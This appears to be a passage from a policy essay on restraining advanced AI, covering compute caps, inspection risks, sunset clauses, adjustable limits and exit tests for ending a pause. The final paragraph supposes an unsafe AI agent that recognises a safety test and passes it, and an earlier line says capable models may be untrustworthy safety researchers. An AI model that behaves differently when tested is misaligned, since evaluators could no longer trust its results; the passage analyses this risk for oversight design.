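Some critics think a short pause would be enough because AI could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems that could help might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones might not be trustworthy. METR's results on designing good evaluations, which is part of safety research, give some support to these doubts. But models are improving at this task. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below.

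Long-lasting rules can also entrench large companies, whose influence over the regulator may grow over time. A compute cap partly offsets this because it stops the richest companies from outspending everyone else on training. Entrenchment is therefore a stronger objection to expensive licences than to the cap.

The risk that a government abuses its inspection powers also builds up over time. If the chance of serious abuse were 2% a year, it would be about 10% over five years and 45% over 30. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control shared between countries. Their comparison is a reason to accept intrusive inspection of systems that could give someone such power, but not of invoice software.

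Finally, a rule can become obsolete while governments still rely on it. A new kind of AI might need little computation, or one country might build a superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the treaty and building their own superintelligence. They could move fast, because the treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. Without those chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

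Waiting to impose restraint until the danger is obvious makes it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive inspection. By then there would also be more chips to find.

### Sunset clauses, tightening and exit tests

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The US ban on some semi-automatic weapons passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and it lapsed in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. Such a clause suits a short delay, because it limits the benefits lost to the delay and forces a review. It works much less well for a restriction meant to last until agents are safe, because a deadlocked legislature would let the restriction expire even if no one had shown that the agents were safe.

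An end date also weakens agreements that rely on companies punishing one another for violations. In the final year, neither of the two invoice vendors would have future cooperation to lose, so both would drop the approval step. Each would expect this and have no reason to comply the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement could collapse at the start.

The possibility of renewal can prevent this. With the profits in the earlier example, vendors that value next year's dollar at 91 cents will comply if they think the agreement has at least a 63% chance of renewal each year. A law with fines doesn't have this weakness, as long as the authority can still punish old breaches after the law expires.

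Regulators can keep a compute cap effective by lowering it periodically. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cap has to fall by two-thirds a year to hold the permitted capability constant. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would drop below GPT-4's training compute in just over three and a half years. The number of chips that inspectors can ignore would have to shrink too. Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

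A fixed schedule for lowering the cap can easily be wrong. If the cap falls threefold a year but efficiency rises sixfold, after three years developers could train models equivalent to eight times the original limit. If efficiency only doubles each year, the cap after three years will be more than three times stricter than intended. Regulators could instead adjust the cap after an annual review, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. They first agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, then agreed in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

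The review would need a good measure of capability, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that none exists, because a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large rise in ability or the reverse. Regulators could partly avoid this problem by measuring how much computation developers now need to match one particular model. They would then need a sample of new models trained near the limit, but a strict research ban would leave few.

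An exit test sets the conditions for ending the rule. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Each extra condition makes a premature exit less likely but prolongs the restraint. A test that nobody could pass would make a temporary rule permanent without anyone having decided that it should be.

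Repeating the test also gives an unsafe agent more chances to pass by mistake. If that chance is 5% each year, the agent has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 years. Requiring it to pass two years in a row would cut the 20-year risk to under 5% if the errors were independent. But an agent that could recognise the test one year could probably recognise it the next, so the second test should use a different method and team.
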